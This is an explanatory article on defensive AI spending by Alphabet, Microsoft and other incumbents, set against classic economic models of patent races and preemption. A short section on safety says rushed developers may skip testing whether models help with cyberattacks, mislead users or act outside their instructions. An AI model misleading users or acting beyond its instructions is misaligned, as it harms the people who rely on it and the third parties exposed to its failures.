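# Defensive investment by established technology firms and the race to build frontier AI

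## What defensive investment means and who is defending what

Since late 2022, the largest American technology companies have put more and more money into artificial intelligence, mostly into data centers and specialized chips for them. Nearly all were already very profitable, and AI threatens some of the businesses that produced those profits. Defensive investment is the part of this spending that a company makes only because of that threat.

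When Alphabet, the parent company of Google, builds a data center, it may be trying both to earn money from AI and to protect search profit that it might otherwise lose. Outsiders can't tell from the building how much each motive contributed. The balance matters because a company that is protecting an old business may spend more than the new one could justify, and may find it harder to wait. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX and arrives at as much as $828 billion of capital spending (money for long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips) in 2026.

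### The terms and the test

An incumbent is a firm that already earns large profits which a new technology could take away. An entrant comes into the market with the new technology and has no such profits to protect. The distinction does not depend on who invented the technology. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, recounts that Google researchers created the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI, then a small research company with no search business to protect, built ChatGPT on it. Both firms now work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and the computing capacity used to build and run them.

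A firm's stake is the difference between what it earns if it wins the race and what it earns if it loses. Some invented numbers show why this can differ so much between firms. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from search advertising, and whoever builds the best AI assistant will earn $20 billion a year from it. If the search company wins, it earns $120 billion. If a newcomer wins, users drift away from search and the company is left with $60 billion. Its stake is therefore $60 billion a year. The newcomer earns either $20 billion or nothing, so its stake is $20 billion. (The example assumes that the search company's own assistant takes nothing away from its advertising, which is generous.)

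If the old profit were safe, customers would still pay for AI, but no other company's assistant could hurt the search business. The company would earn $120 billion if it won and $100 billion if it lost, so its stake would shrink to $20 billion, the same as the newcomer's. A firm's defensive investment is the amount it spends beyond what it would spend if its existing profits were safe from others' AI.

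An executive can sincerely fear for the company's survival while approving a project that isn't defensive by this test, because it would have paid for itself without the threat. Suppose a new data center would raise the search company's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth $6 billion a year if the search business is under threat and $2 billion if it is safe. If the data center costs $1 billion a year, the company builds it in both cases, and none of the money is defensive. If it costs $4 billion a year, the company builds it only under threat, and all of the money is defensive. Statements of fear are therefore much better evidence of how much the company has at stake than of how much it invests defensively, which also depends on what each project costs and what else it brings in.

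### Four motives behind the same dollar

The most obvious reason to build data centers is new revenue, and a firm needs no defensive motive to build ones that paying customers will fill. Alphabet rents computing capacity and AI models to other businesses through Google Cloud. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts that unit's revenue at $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103 percent in a year. Google Cloud's operating income (profit before interest, taxes and investment gains) rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion.

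A firm may also build to protect existing profits, by keeping customers who would otherwise leave. Google now places AI-written answers above its ordinary search results and offers AI Mode, in which users put longer questions to a model. These features seem to cost it money. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 14.5 percent to 12 percent, and that Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, blamed "lower monetization we're seeing in AI mode." One good reason to push a product that earns less than the one it displaces is that users would otherwise get the same thing from another company. A more optimistic explanation is that AI increases the use of search and the company expects advertising to catch up later. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits its AI investments with the fastest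 growth in search queries in five years, according to Xinhua. In that case, Google might have done much the same without a rival, if perhaps more slowly.

Defensive investment can also aim to keep rivals from entering at all, which requires a firm to act before they arrive. It might build so much capacity, or tie up so many suppliers, that a newcomer decides not to try. It is too late to deter the AI developers already in the market, but this strategy could still deter others from training frontier models. Azoulay and colleagues (2024) predict that incumbents' control of scarce inputs such as computing capacity will confine most newcomers to the "application layer", meaning products that run on somebody else's model. Their prediction does not depend on whether incumbents intend to exclude newcomers, because a company that buys every chip it can get for its own use also leaves fewer for others.

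Lastly, a firm may spend to match an existing rival. Microsoft and Google both sell cloud computing, and if only one of them adds AI capacity, the other will probably lose contracts. Spending to keep existing customers counts as defensive under the test, but spending to win customers who have not yet chosen a supplier is ordinary competition for new revenue, even if it feels defensive to the people doing it. Likewise, a firm that spends to keep a rival out of a market that does not yet exist is guarding future profits, which the test excludes.

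One data center can serve all of these purposes. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that it files with the American securities regulator, explains the capital spending as a way to meet demand from users and business customers and to support internal research, but does not break the spending down by purpose. Alphabet develops its frontier models centrally, for all of its businesses, and reports the cost in a separate category that lost $16.8 billion in 2025. An outsider cannot tell from these accounts how much of the research Alphabet did for search and how much for the cloud, let alone how much it would have done if its search business had not been under threat.

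### Whose profits are at risk

The threat differs from firm to firm, since the firms earn their money in different ways.

| Incumbent | Profits at risk | How others' AI could take them |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Search advertising | People put their questions to a rival's chatbot and never see Google's ads |
| Microsoft | Office software, Windows and cloud services | Businesses buy AI assistants from someone else, or need fewer paid software licenses once AI does the work |
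| Amazon | Cloud services and online shopping | Businesses choose a cloud for its AI, and shopping assistants send buyers to other stores |
| Meta | Social media advertising | People spend their time with chatbots or AI-made entertainment on other services |
| Apple | Devices | Another company's assistant becomes the main way to use a phone, or a new device replaces the phone |

The right-hand column lists possibilities, some of which may never happen, but the amounts at risk are partly on record.

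Alphabet depends heavily on search, but that dependence is falling. Search and a few smaller properties brought in $224.5 billion of the company's $402.8 billion revenue in 2025, according to its annual report. Alphabet does not publish the profit from search alone, but Google Services, the division that holds search, YouTube, Android and devices, had an operating income of $139.4 billion. This was more than the whole company's $129.0 billion because the central AI research and the experimental businesses lost money. Google Cloud contributed $13.9 billion, about a tenth of the company's operating income. By the third quarter of 2026, the cloud's share had risen to more than a quarter, calculated from figures reported by Xinhua.

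In that same quarter, search fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time because cloud revenue doubled, while search revenue grew by 12 percent. Landymore presents the smaller share as a sign of damage, which seems to be a misreading. The change means that Alphabet has a growing AI business that would justify a good deal of building by itself, so there is less reason to call its spending defensive than there was a year earlier.

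The annual report also describes the threat in terms close to the definition of defensive investment. Alphabet warns that new entrants may change how people find information online, which could force it to "expend significant resources to develop and operate equal or better products". This warning appears among the risk factors, where companies list nearly everything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over a danger left out. It therefore shows that Alphabet's lawyers thought the threat was possible, but not how much the threat influenced the company's budget.

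Microsoft's largest profits come from office software. In January to March 2026, the division that sells it, which also includes the professional network LinkedIn, earned $20.97 billion of the company's $38.40 billion operating income, according to OpenCapital, a site that compiles company accounts. The main cloud division earned another $13.75 billion. In the *Risk Factors* of its annual report for fiscal 2025, Microsoft says it is investing in AI "across the entire company" while "new competitors continue to enter the market". Microsoft (2026) still reported a 21 percent rise in operating income, to $155.2 billion, for the year to June 2026.

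Rising profits do not show whether the danger is real, because an incumbent that is defending itself well and one that was never in danger would both report good results. Any estimate of what an incumbent stands to lose therefore depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the investment, and reasonable people can differ about that.

Azoulay and colleagues point out that competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine, Meta's social network and Amazon's store. The three firms kept their customers through better execution, continued improvement and network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join. This ought to reassure Amazon and Meta, because a newcomer with a good model still lacks the customers. But an AI assistant may not need to copy the store or the social network. If people ask the assistant what to buy, its owner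 stands between Amazon and the shopper, and much of Amazon's old advantage could be worth less, though nobody has yet shown how far this will go.

Three of the leading frontier developers began as entrants. A group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. None of them had an older business that AI could harm. xAI is now part of SpaceX, but it remains an entrant because better chatbots do not obviously threaten SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses. An entrant can also gain a business to defend. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and OpenAI could lose users to newer entrants.

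Many firms are incumbents in one market and entrants in another. Microsoft is an incumbent in software but, in effect, an entrant in search. Its search engine, Bing, is old, but its search advertising sits in a division with Windows and the Xbox game console, and the whole division earned only $3.67 billion in that same quarter of 2026. If AI answers ruined the market for search advertising, Microsoft would lose little and Alphabet a great deal, which gives Microsoft a reason to push such answers hard. In office software the positions are reversed. Google, which has much less to lose there than Microsoft, builds its Gemini models into Workspace, its rival to Microsoft's programs. Whether a company is an incumbent, and how much it has to lose, therefore has to be judged separately for each market.

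### Why a race bears on safety

Before a developer releases a model, its staff can test whether the model will help someone carry out a cyberattack, mislead its users, or act outside its instructions, and then try to fix the problems they find. This takes weeks, skilled people and a lot of computing time. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to use those people and computers to finish the model sooner instead.

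Outsiders have reason to worry when AI developers cut corners, because the harm from a failed model falls partly on them. Firms cut corners in many industries, but they usually bear the consequences themselves. If criminals use a poorly tested model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, and the developer bears only what courts, regulators or departing customers impose on it.

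A developer deciding whether to test for another month can compare two amounts. The expected loss from waiting is the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by its stake. The expected gain is the fall in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by what the disaster would cost the developer. Neither amount includes the harm to everyone else. In the earlier example, if a month's delay lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points, waiting costs the threatened search company an expected $3 billion a year and the newcomer $1 billion. This gives the incumbent more reason to hurry. But the incumbent also has $100 billion a year of older profit, some of which a scandal over its own AI could destroy, and the newcomer has nothing comparable to lose. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much of the old business a disaster would put at risk.

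Safety work can slow a developer down, but it can also help it compete. Some testing improves the product, and a bank or a hospital may refuse to buy a model without it. Azoulay and colleagues count safety and governance procedures among the six assets that a frontier developer needs, along with others such as computing capacity and private training data. Where customers insist on testing, a developer can do more of it and still win. Speed and safety conflict most over dangers that buyers do not notice or that fall on other people, since a developer gains few sales by removing them.

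## Why an established firm may pay more than a newcomer, or less

In the earlier search example, the incumbent's stake was three times the newcomer's, but that is not a general rule. An incumbent has profits to protect, but it also has less need to hurry, and its inventions partly replace products it already sells. Economists built three well-known models of this problem between 1962 and 1983. The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about who else can innovate and whether anyone knows when the discovery will come.

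### A monopolist that nobody can challenge

The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), asked whether a cheaper way of making a product is worth more to a monopolist or to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. His model assumes that each unit costs the same to make however many a firm produces, and that the inventor can collect royalties without difficulty. It also assumes that only the monopolist can invent in the monopolized industry, so its position is perfectly safe.

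Suppose that customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and that a unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. If an invention lowers the cost to 50, the best price falls to 75 and the profit rises to 625, so the monopolist gains 225. In a competitive industry, the price is 60 and customers buy 40 units. An outside inventor can charge firms a royalty of up to 10 per unit, because they would go back to the old method if it were any higher. A royalty of 10 on 40 units brings in 400, nearly twice the monopolist's gain.

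If the invention instead lowers the cost to 10, a monopolist using the new method would charge 55, which is less than the old method costs. Economists call such an innovation drastic, because firms using the old method can't compete even with a monopoly price. The inventor sets a royalty of 45 and earns 2,025, the full profit of a monopolist. A firm that was already the monopolist would also earn 2,025 but would give up its old 400, so it gains only 1,625, a reduction known as the replacement effect. Arrow proved that the outside inventor always gains more. As the size of the invention increases, the difference between the two gains grows until it equals the monopolist's old profit, but the ratio of the outsider's gain to the monopolist's shrinks, so old profits discourage small improvements proportionally more than large ones.

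Arrow's proof is narrower than people often assume. It compares two industries and doesn't model a race between an incumbent and a newcomer. Arrow even classed a monopoly as closer to competition if new firms could break into it with their own inventions. The proof also covers only inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, the ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product that competes with the old one, even if the monopolist fears no entry. An outsider with the new product would have to compete against the old one, whereas a monopolist that owns both can keep them from undercutting each other.

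### When losing lets a rival in

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that a monopolist is safe from entry in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) presents their model as an auction for a single patent that an outsider needs to enter the market. The monopolist and the outsider both know what the patent is worth to each of them, and only the winner pays.

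Let V be the incumbent's profit if it wins the bidding. If the entrant wins, the incumbent earns L and the entrant earns E. A monopolist earns more than two competing sellers combined, so V > L + E, which means V − L > E. The incumbent would bid up to V − L, and the entrant would bid up to E. Because of this difference, called the efficiency effect, the incumbent wins at a price of E and remains a monopolist.

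Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year. It would earn 120 if it alone had a new product and 50 if an entrant had it instead, in which case the entrant would earn 40. If there is no potential entrant, the product is worth 20 to the incumbent (120 minus 100). If the entrant is also bidding for the product, it is worth 70 to the incumbent (120 minus 50), while the entrant will pay at most 40. So 50 of the 70 the incumbent is willing to pay is defensive.

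The incumbent can end up spending much less than the most it would be willing to pay. If the product costs 15 to develop, an incumbent facing no threat spends 15, but a threatened one has to match the entrant's 40, so its defensive investment is the extra 25. The incumbent might even buy a patent it has no use for. If the new product were no better than the old one, the incumbent would earn 100 with or without the patent, yet it would still pay up to 50 to keep the patent from the entrant, and could then leave it unused.

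The result depends on the old product keeping some value. If the new product makes the old one worthless, the firm that owns the new product earns 120 and the other earns nothing, so each would pay up to 120 for it. The efficiency effect disappears because only one seller remains, whoever wins. But the incumbent's defensive motive grows. The new product is still worth only 20 to a safe incumbent, so the other 100 is defensive. An incumbent's spending can therefore be mostly defensive even when it has no more reason to spend than a newcomer.

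### When nobody knows the date of discovery

In an auction, the higher bidder is certain to get the patent, but a firm that spends more on research may still lose. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replaced the auction with a race that either firm might win at any moment. Each firm chooses how much research to do, which sets its hazard, the probability per year that it makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet. A higher hazard costs more each year, and each further increase costs more than the last. Both firms pay until one of them succeeds.

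Take the new product that destroys the old one. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 120 a year forever is worth 1,200 on the day of discovery. Write a for the incumbent's hazard, b for the entrant's, and k for what each spends on research in a year. The race is then worth:

Incumbent: (100 + 1,200a − k) / (0.10 + a + b)

Entrant: (1,200b − k) / (0.10 + a + b)

The numerator of each fraction is what the firm expects to take in during a year of racing. The denominator discounts this for interest and for the chance that the race ends. The formulas differ only in the 100 that the incumbent keeps earning from its old product until someone makes the discovery.

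Suppose each firm has a hazard of 0.2, roughly a one-in-five chance of discovery each year, and spends 10 a year on research. The race is then worth 660 to the incumbent and 460 to the entrant. An immediate discovery would raise either firm's value to 1,200, a gain of 540 for the incumbent and 740 for the entrant. One more percentage point of hazard is therefore worth 5.4 a year to the incumbent and 7.4 to the entrant. The incumbent gains less from faster research because its own success would end an income that the entrant never had.

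These incentives are for one chosen level of effort, but the conclusion also holds when both firms choose their effort freely and face the same research costs. Vickers proves this by contradiction. Suppose the incumbent did at least as much research as the entrant. Each firm adds research until the cost of slightly raising its chance of discovery equals the gain from discovering immediately. The incumbent would therefore have at least as much to gain from immediate discovery, so being in the race would be worth no more to it than to the entrant. But the incumbent could match the entrant's effort and have the same chance of discovery, while facing a rival no more active than the entrant's and still collecting its existing profit. Being in the race must then be worth more to the incumbent, which contradicts the previous step. So the entrant does more research and wins more than half the time.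 Against several identical challengers, the incumbent's chance of winning is below an equal share.

If the old product survives, an incumbent that loses still earns 50 a year, which is worth 500, and the entrant's prize falls to 400. The remaining figures below come from adding 500b to the top of the incumbent's formula and replacing 1,200 with 400 in the entrant's. The auction figures are the most each firm would pay, and the race figures are the yearly value of one more percentage point of hazard.

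| Setting | Safe incumbent | Threatened incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, old product survives | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| Auction, old product destroyed | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Race, old product survives | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Race, old product destroyed | 1.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 |

In both races, the incumbent hurries far more under threat than it would if it were safe. Whether it hurries more than the entrant depends on what happens to the old product and how close the discovery is. If the hazards are equal and the old product survives, the incumbent has the stronger incentive only when each hazard is above about 0.067 a year, meaning an average wait of less than seven and a half years for a discovery by either firm. If the discovery is further off, the profit the incumbent earns while it waits outweighs the danger of losing that profit. Reinganum's reversal therefore applies not only to fully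 drastic innovations but also to some that leave the old product with a little value.

Gilbert and Newbery replied that uncertainty was not the whole explanation, because their incumbent could commit before the entrant moved, while Reinganum's firms chose at the same time. Vickers concludes that both assumptions matter, and that neither order of moves is satisfactory when each firm decides only once. The models also make opposite assumptions about progress. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in races of Reinganum's type, past research has no effect on the present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. In models without uncertainty, an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leader shut its rival out. AI development presumably lies between the two, since chips and know-how carry over from one AI system to the next but the timing of breakthroughs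 is unpredictable.

### Many entrants, buyouts and mistaken managers

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent has to win only one patent to keep entrants out. Even if several outsiders want it, the incumbent needs to bid only what the patent is worth to one of them. Vickers shows that when there are N separate patents, any one of which would let the entrant in, the incumbent must pay the entrant's full value for every one. In the example, shutting out the entrant is worth 70. One patent costs 40 but two cost 80, so the incumbent gives up on exclusion if there are two. New routes into the market also keep appearing, so the incumbent may have to pay again next year. After entry, the incumbent may still want the new product, but will pay only up to what it adds to the incumbent's profit when competing with the entrant.

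Free entry by many firms may have the opposite effect if they are all competing for the same discovery. Etro argues in *Innovation by Leaders* that an incumbent that commits first then has more incentive to invest than any outsider, and that Arrow's replacement effect disappears. The likely reason is that outsiders keep joining until entry is no longer profitable. If the incumbent does more research, fewer of them join, and the discovery comes at about the same time as before. The incumbent therefore can't preserve its old profit by going slowly.

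Incumbents that share a market have trouble defending it together. Vickers shows this for firms that sell the same product, where a patent doesn't reduce costs and only lets a new firm enter the market. For example, a monopolist might earn 36, two competing firms 16 each, and three firms 9 each. The monopolist would lose 20 by letting in a newcomer, which would gain 16, so it outbids the newcomer for the patent. If there are already two firms, each would lose only 7, while the newcomer would gain 9. Together the two would lose 14, more than the newcomer's 9, but each would rather the other paid to keep the newcomer out. By this logic, the defensive motive should be stronger in web search, which one company dominates, than in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google already compete.

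A newcomer may enter in the hope that the incumbent will buy it, rather than to compete. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that this possibility removes the incumbent's advantage. Suppose the entrant in the example wins the patent. If the firms stay separate, the incumbent earns 50 and the entrant 40. One firm owning both products would earn 120, so a sale creates 30 to share. If they split it equally, the incumbent pays 55 for the product and keeps 65. The incumbent would have earned 120 by winning the patent itself, so winning is now worth 55 to each firm, instead of 70 to the incumbent and 40 to the entrant. The two values are equal however the firms divide the 30, so the firm with the cheaper research wins.

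This only works if competition authorities allow the sale. In 1985, Vickers thought it very unlikely that they would permit a deal that preserved a monopoly, and judged that Gilbert and Newbery's argument survived in most cases. Later acquisitions in the technology industry make his view look too confident. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* lists many, including Google's purchases of Android and YouTube and Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Few of the targets sold a direct replacement for the buyer's main product, though Instagram came close. A founder could reasonably have expected an offer from a large company, which made entry more attractive and outright exclusion less necessary.

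These calculations assume that managers know the numbers. If the incumbent's managers believe an entrant would reduce their profit from 100 to 90, when the true figure is 50, they will bid no more than 30 and lose to an entrant that bids 40. If they instead expect their profit to fall to zero, they will pay up to 120 for something worth 70. Overestimating the loss costs little in an auction, where the incumbent pays only enough to beat the entrant, but in a research race it leads to overspending.

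A slow response does not prove misjudgment, however. Schivardi and Schneider (2008), in *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change*, model an incumbent and a startup that improve an old and a new technology while still learning which has more potential. The incumbent can reasonably hold back because the new technology may turn out to be worse. *Disruptive Timing* adds that an entrant can delay or rush its move to make a response harder for the incumbent to justify. According to the same article, incumbents that respond late and survive are far more common than the original theory of disruption suggested.

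### What happened in hard disk drives

The replacement effect and the wish to get ahead of rivals usually operate together, so a record of who innovated first is not enough to separate them. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) separates them with a model of the hard disk industry. In two decades, the industry went through several sizes of disk and lost many of its leading manufacturers. The data come from annual industry reports on nearly every manufacturer in the world, with 178 firms over 23 years in Igami's 2013 draft. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size of disk, and those that did moved about two years later than the entrants.

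The analysis focuses on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both went into desktop computers and so competed for the same buyers. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two, and from that calculated what a firm would earn with either product, or both, against any number of rivals. Igami then estimated the costs of adopting the new drive that best explain when firms actually adopted it, entered or quit, assuming that each firm looked ahead and expected its rivals to do the same.

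Igami used the model to remove one motive at a time and measure how far incumbents trailed entrants in adopting the new drive. In the draft, the gap between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted it, averaged over the early years, is 10.32 percentage points. To remove cannibalization (the loss of a firm's own old sales to its new product), Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. The gap fell to 5.27 points. When firms instead ignored their influence on rivals, which removes the motive for preemption, the gap was 16.45 points, about 59 percent wider than with both motives present.

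The published article, with revised estimates, attributes at least 57 percent of the gap to cannibalization. So the replacement effect outweighed the incentive to get ahead of rivals, even though that incentive was strong.

Igami estimates that adopting the new drive cost incumbents 1.99 and entrants 4.60, on the model's scale. This is evidence against the popular explanation that sluggish organizations cause such delays. When the draft sets both costs to 3.30, the gap rises to 51.73 points. But the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry, and they could recover 4.00 of it by leaving. Their cost of innovation alone may have been as little as 0.60, which would make them better innovators than the incumbents. The draft also gives no standard errors for these costs, so readers can't tell how precise they are.

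The model assumes that every firm has the same correct forecast of demand and costs, so it cannot be used to measure how much of the delay came from managers who failed to see the change coming. The industry also had 11 incumbents at the start of the period. None could have kept the new drive out of the market alone, and any that tried would have shared the benefit with the others. A company that dominates its market, as Google does in search, has a stronger reason to act against entrants than any disk manufacturer had. The 57 percent figure is good evidence that profits from existing products can slow a capable firm under threat, but it is a poor estimate of how much they slow Google.

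### Which case is search advertising?

Before ChatGPT, Google's position was close to that of Arrow's monopolist. Answering questions directly would have let people skip the page of search results and its advertisements, and no rival was offering such answers. The replacement effect, a monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate when a new product would displace its existing profits, would explain why OpenAI, rather than Google, turned Google's transformer design into a popular chatbot. But Google may also have doubted the technology's usefulness or worried about publishing wrong answers, and the economic models can't be used to choose between these explanations.

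Alphabet has been a threatened incumbent since ChatGPT, and with several entrants already in the market, it is left to compete for users. This contest has no single finishing line like the one assumed in models of patent races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, therefore model AI rivals as firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with the other's.

Search revenue has so far kept growing despite chatbots, so Alphabet is closer to the case in which the old product survives and the incumbent has more reason to hurry than the newcomer. But that case assumes that a single owner of search and chatbots would earn more than Google and its rivals earn separately, which is doubtful here. The assumption is plausible where they compete for the same advertisers, but less so for subscriptions and programming tools, which take little business from search. If OpenAI can earn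 money from these that Google could not, OpenAI may have more at stake.

If chatbots begin to replace search outright, newcomers should have the greater reason to hurry, as in Reinganum's model. But the model assumes that the incumbent's old profit stays steady until the discovery, while chatbots would erode Alphabet's search profit year by year, leaving it less to gain by waiting. If the old product in the example earned only 50 a year during the race, one more percentage point of hazard would be worth 6.4 a year to the incumbent instead of 5.4, compared with 7.4 to the entrant. If the old product earned nothing, the extra point would be worth the same to both.

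## Moving early to stop a rival from moving first

The models so far are about how much a firm will spend to win. A firm also has to choose when to spend, and it has a reason to wait because the same equipment usually gets cheaper. Preemption means investing earlier than the firm otherwise would so that a rival does not invest first.

### How the threat brings the date forward

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies how the threat of a rival moving first affects when firms adopt a new technology. In the basic model, two identical firms can each adopt once, at any time. Both know what the technology is worth, the cost of adopting it falls over time, and each firm sees immediately when the other adopts.

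Suppose that adopting a technology costs 1,000 today, that this cost falls continuously at 20 percent a year, and that the interest rate is 10 percent. Two rival firms each earn 35 a year before either adopts. If only one has adopted, it earns 95 a year and its rival earns 30. Once both have adopted, each earns 45.

The firm that adopts second saves 30 percent of the cost for each year it waits (10 percent in interest and 20 percent because the price falls), but loses the extra 15 it would earn that year with the technology. It therefore adopts after 15 years, when the cost has fallen to 50, since 30 percent of 50 is 15.

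A firm that was sure of being first would make the same comparison. It would gain 60 a year by adopting, so it would wait until the cost fell to 200, after 8 years. But a rival that expects it to move in year 8 does better by moving slightly earlier, and the first firm then does better by moving earlier still. This continues back to the date at which leading is worth no more than following, which in the example is year 4, when the technology still costs 450. Before then, each firm would rather let the other go first.

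| First adoption | Cost to the leader | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 8, by a firm sure of being first | 200 | 417 | 350 |
| Year 4, under the threat of preemption | 450 | 339 | 339 |
| Year 17, by both firms together | 33 | 362 | 362 |
| Never | None | 350 | 350 |

The values are a firm's total future earnings minus the cost of adopting, discounted to today. The threat that its rival will move first makes the leader adopt four years early and pay more than twice as much, which eliminates the whole advantage of leading. In this example, both firms would have been better off if nobody had invented the technology.

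Fudenberg and Tirole proved that the threat of preemption equalizes the payoffs from moving first and second when there are two firms, but not generally when there are more. They also found that both firms can wait if moving first gains them little enough. If a firm earned only 55 a year while it alone had the technology, neither could do better by moving first than if both waited until year 17.

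The result also depends on firms being unable to commit in advance to an adoption date. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) contrasts this result with an earlier model by Reinganum, in which each firm fixes its date at the outset. Neither firm can then respond to the other's plan, so the firm that goes first keeps its advantage.

### When one firm has more to lose

Now suppose one of the two firms is an incumbent with an older business that earns another 40 a year, and everything else stays the same. The incumbent keeps this income if it adopts first but loses it for good if the rival adopts first.

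Without a rival, the incumbent would still adopt in year 8, since the older business earns the same before and after. With a rival, it would be willing to lead after six months, at a cost of about 900, if that were the only way to stay ahead. But the rival does not want to lead before year 4, so the incumbent can wait until just before then and pay 450. If the older business earned 80 a year instead of 40, the incumbent would be willing to lead today, but it would still wait until just before year 4.

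The date of the first adoption depends on when the rival would be willing to lead. If the rival could earn 115 a year while ahead instead of 95, it would be ready to lead after about 2.4 years, and the incumbent would have to move then. If the older business were completely safe, the first adoption would still come in year 4, though either firm might make it. The threat to the incumbent's old profit therefore determines which firm moves first, but not how soon. The same logic applies in the patent auction, where the incumbent has to pay only enough to beat the entrant.

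In *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, Smirnov and Wait (2018) prove this more generally for unequal firms whose gain from leading rises steadily until a best date. The stronger firm enters when its rival becomes willing to lead, or at its own best date if that comes sooner.

The rule fails if the incumbent can recover quickly. Suppose it would get its older profit back as soon as it caught up. It would then follow after about 8.5 years rather than 15, so the rival would have too little time alone to cover the cost of leading, no matter when it moved. The incumbent could safely wait until year 8. Here having more to lose slows the race, because the rival knows how strongly the incumbent would respond.

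An industry leader may also prefer not to move first if it can cheaply copy a rival's discovery, because the rival then pays for the research. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

Smirnov and Wait show that a different problem arises when a firm can adopt one technology now or a better one later. A firm that expects its rival to preempt it may enter even earlier with the worse technology, which they call blocking entry. In their example, the firm enters before its rival is willing to lead, so the rival's willingness to lead no longer determines the date of entry.

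According to *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption* (Riordan, 1992), controls on prices and entry make preemption less attractive, and the slower adoption that follows is often beneficial. Sometimes the controls discourage one firm so much that the other adopts first instead, and one of the two then adopts sooner than it would have without them.

### When a laggard gives up

A firm can fall behind during the years it spends developing a technology, which can't happen in a model with a single date of adoption. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* begins with a race in which a firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The prize is large enough for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end. A firm that starts even slightly earlier has the race to itself, although the other could have won by luck if it had competed. If both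 competed, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to profit from continuing whatever the other did. The laggard foresees that it would be the one to quit, so it never starts.

This changes once a laggard can jump ahead. If the research needs a preliminary discovery, for example, the less experienced firm might make it first and become the favorite. A laggard can also catch up unnoticed if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay.

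Suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 100, and in each period a firm can take one step for 10 or sprint two steps for 30. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and an exact tie gives each an even chance. Neither sees the other's move until the period ends. When the firms are level with one step to go, both sprint, and each has an expected payoff of 20. If one firm has one step left and the other has two, the expected payoff is 70 for the leader and zero for the laggard. The laggard gives up 60 percent of the time and sprints the rest, and the leader has to sprint 40 percent of the time to keep the laggard from catching up. A laggard that is two steps behind drops out, and the leader goes back to taking one step at a time.

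The lead needed to make a laggard quit shrinks as the delay in observing rivals' progress gets shorter. Secrecy therefore keeps more firms in the race, while a leader that can watch its rivals closely can discourage them with a very small lead.

In other models, too, races are most intense when the firms are close. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that the leader in a two-stage race does more research than the follower, and that both do more if the follower catches up. Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985, 1987) also studied firms that become discouraged when they fall behind. Fudenberg and Koh describe the firms in these models as observing and responding to each other's progress.

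A leader can stay ahead without profiting from it. In a model by Riordan and Salant (1994), firms can adopt one new technology after another. If they compete on price, the same firm makes every adoption, but adopting early enough to preempt its rivals uses up all of its profit.

### Why a firm might wait anyway

All of this assumes that firms know what the technology will be worth. If they don't, and the investment is hard to reverse, waiting has value because they may learn that they should not invest.

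Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, weighs the value of waiting against the fear of preemption. Two firms can each start a research project, and the first to succeed wins a prize whose value changes unpredictably. Suppose a project costs 100, its hazard rate of success is 0.2 a year, and the interest rate is 4 percent. A project without a competitor then breaks even when the prize is worth 120. If the prize's value typically moves by 20 percent a year, Weeds's formulas imply that a firm with no rival should wait until the prize is worth 240. When two firms compete, one invests at 126, so the fear of being second removes nearly all of the value of waiting.

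If the prize typically moves by 49 percent a year, a firm on its own should wait until it is worth 575. Two rivals can both hold off until it reaches 1,054, which is even longer. Each knows that starting would soon bring the other in and begin an expensive race. There is also a second possible outcome, in which one firm invests at 165 only because it fears that the other will. Weeds considers this somewhat irrational, since both would gain by waiting. (According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the danger of a catastrophe that would hit both firms does not restore this restraint.)

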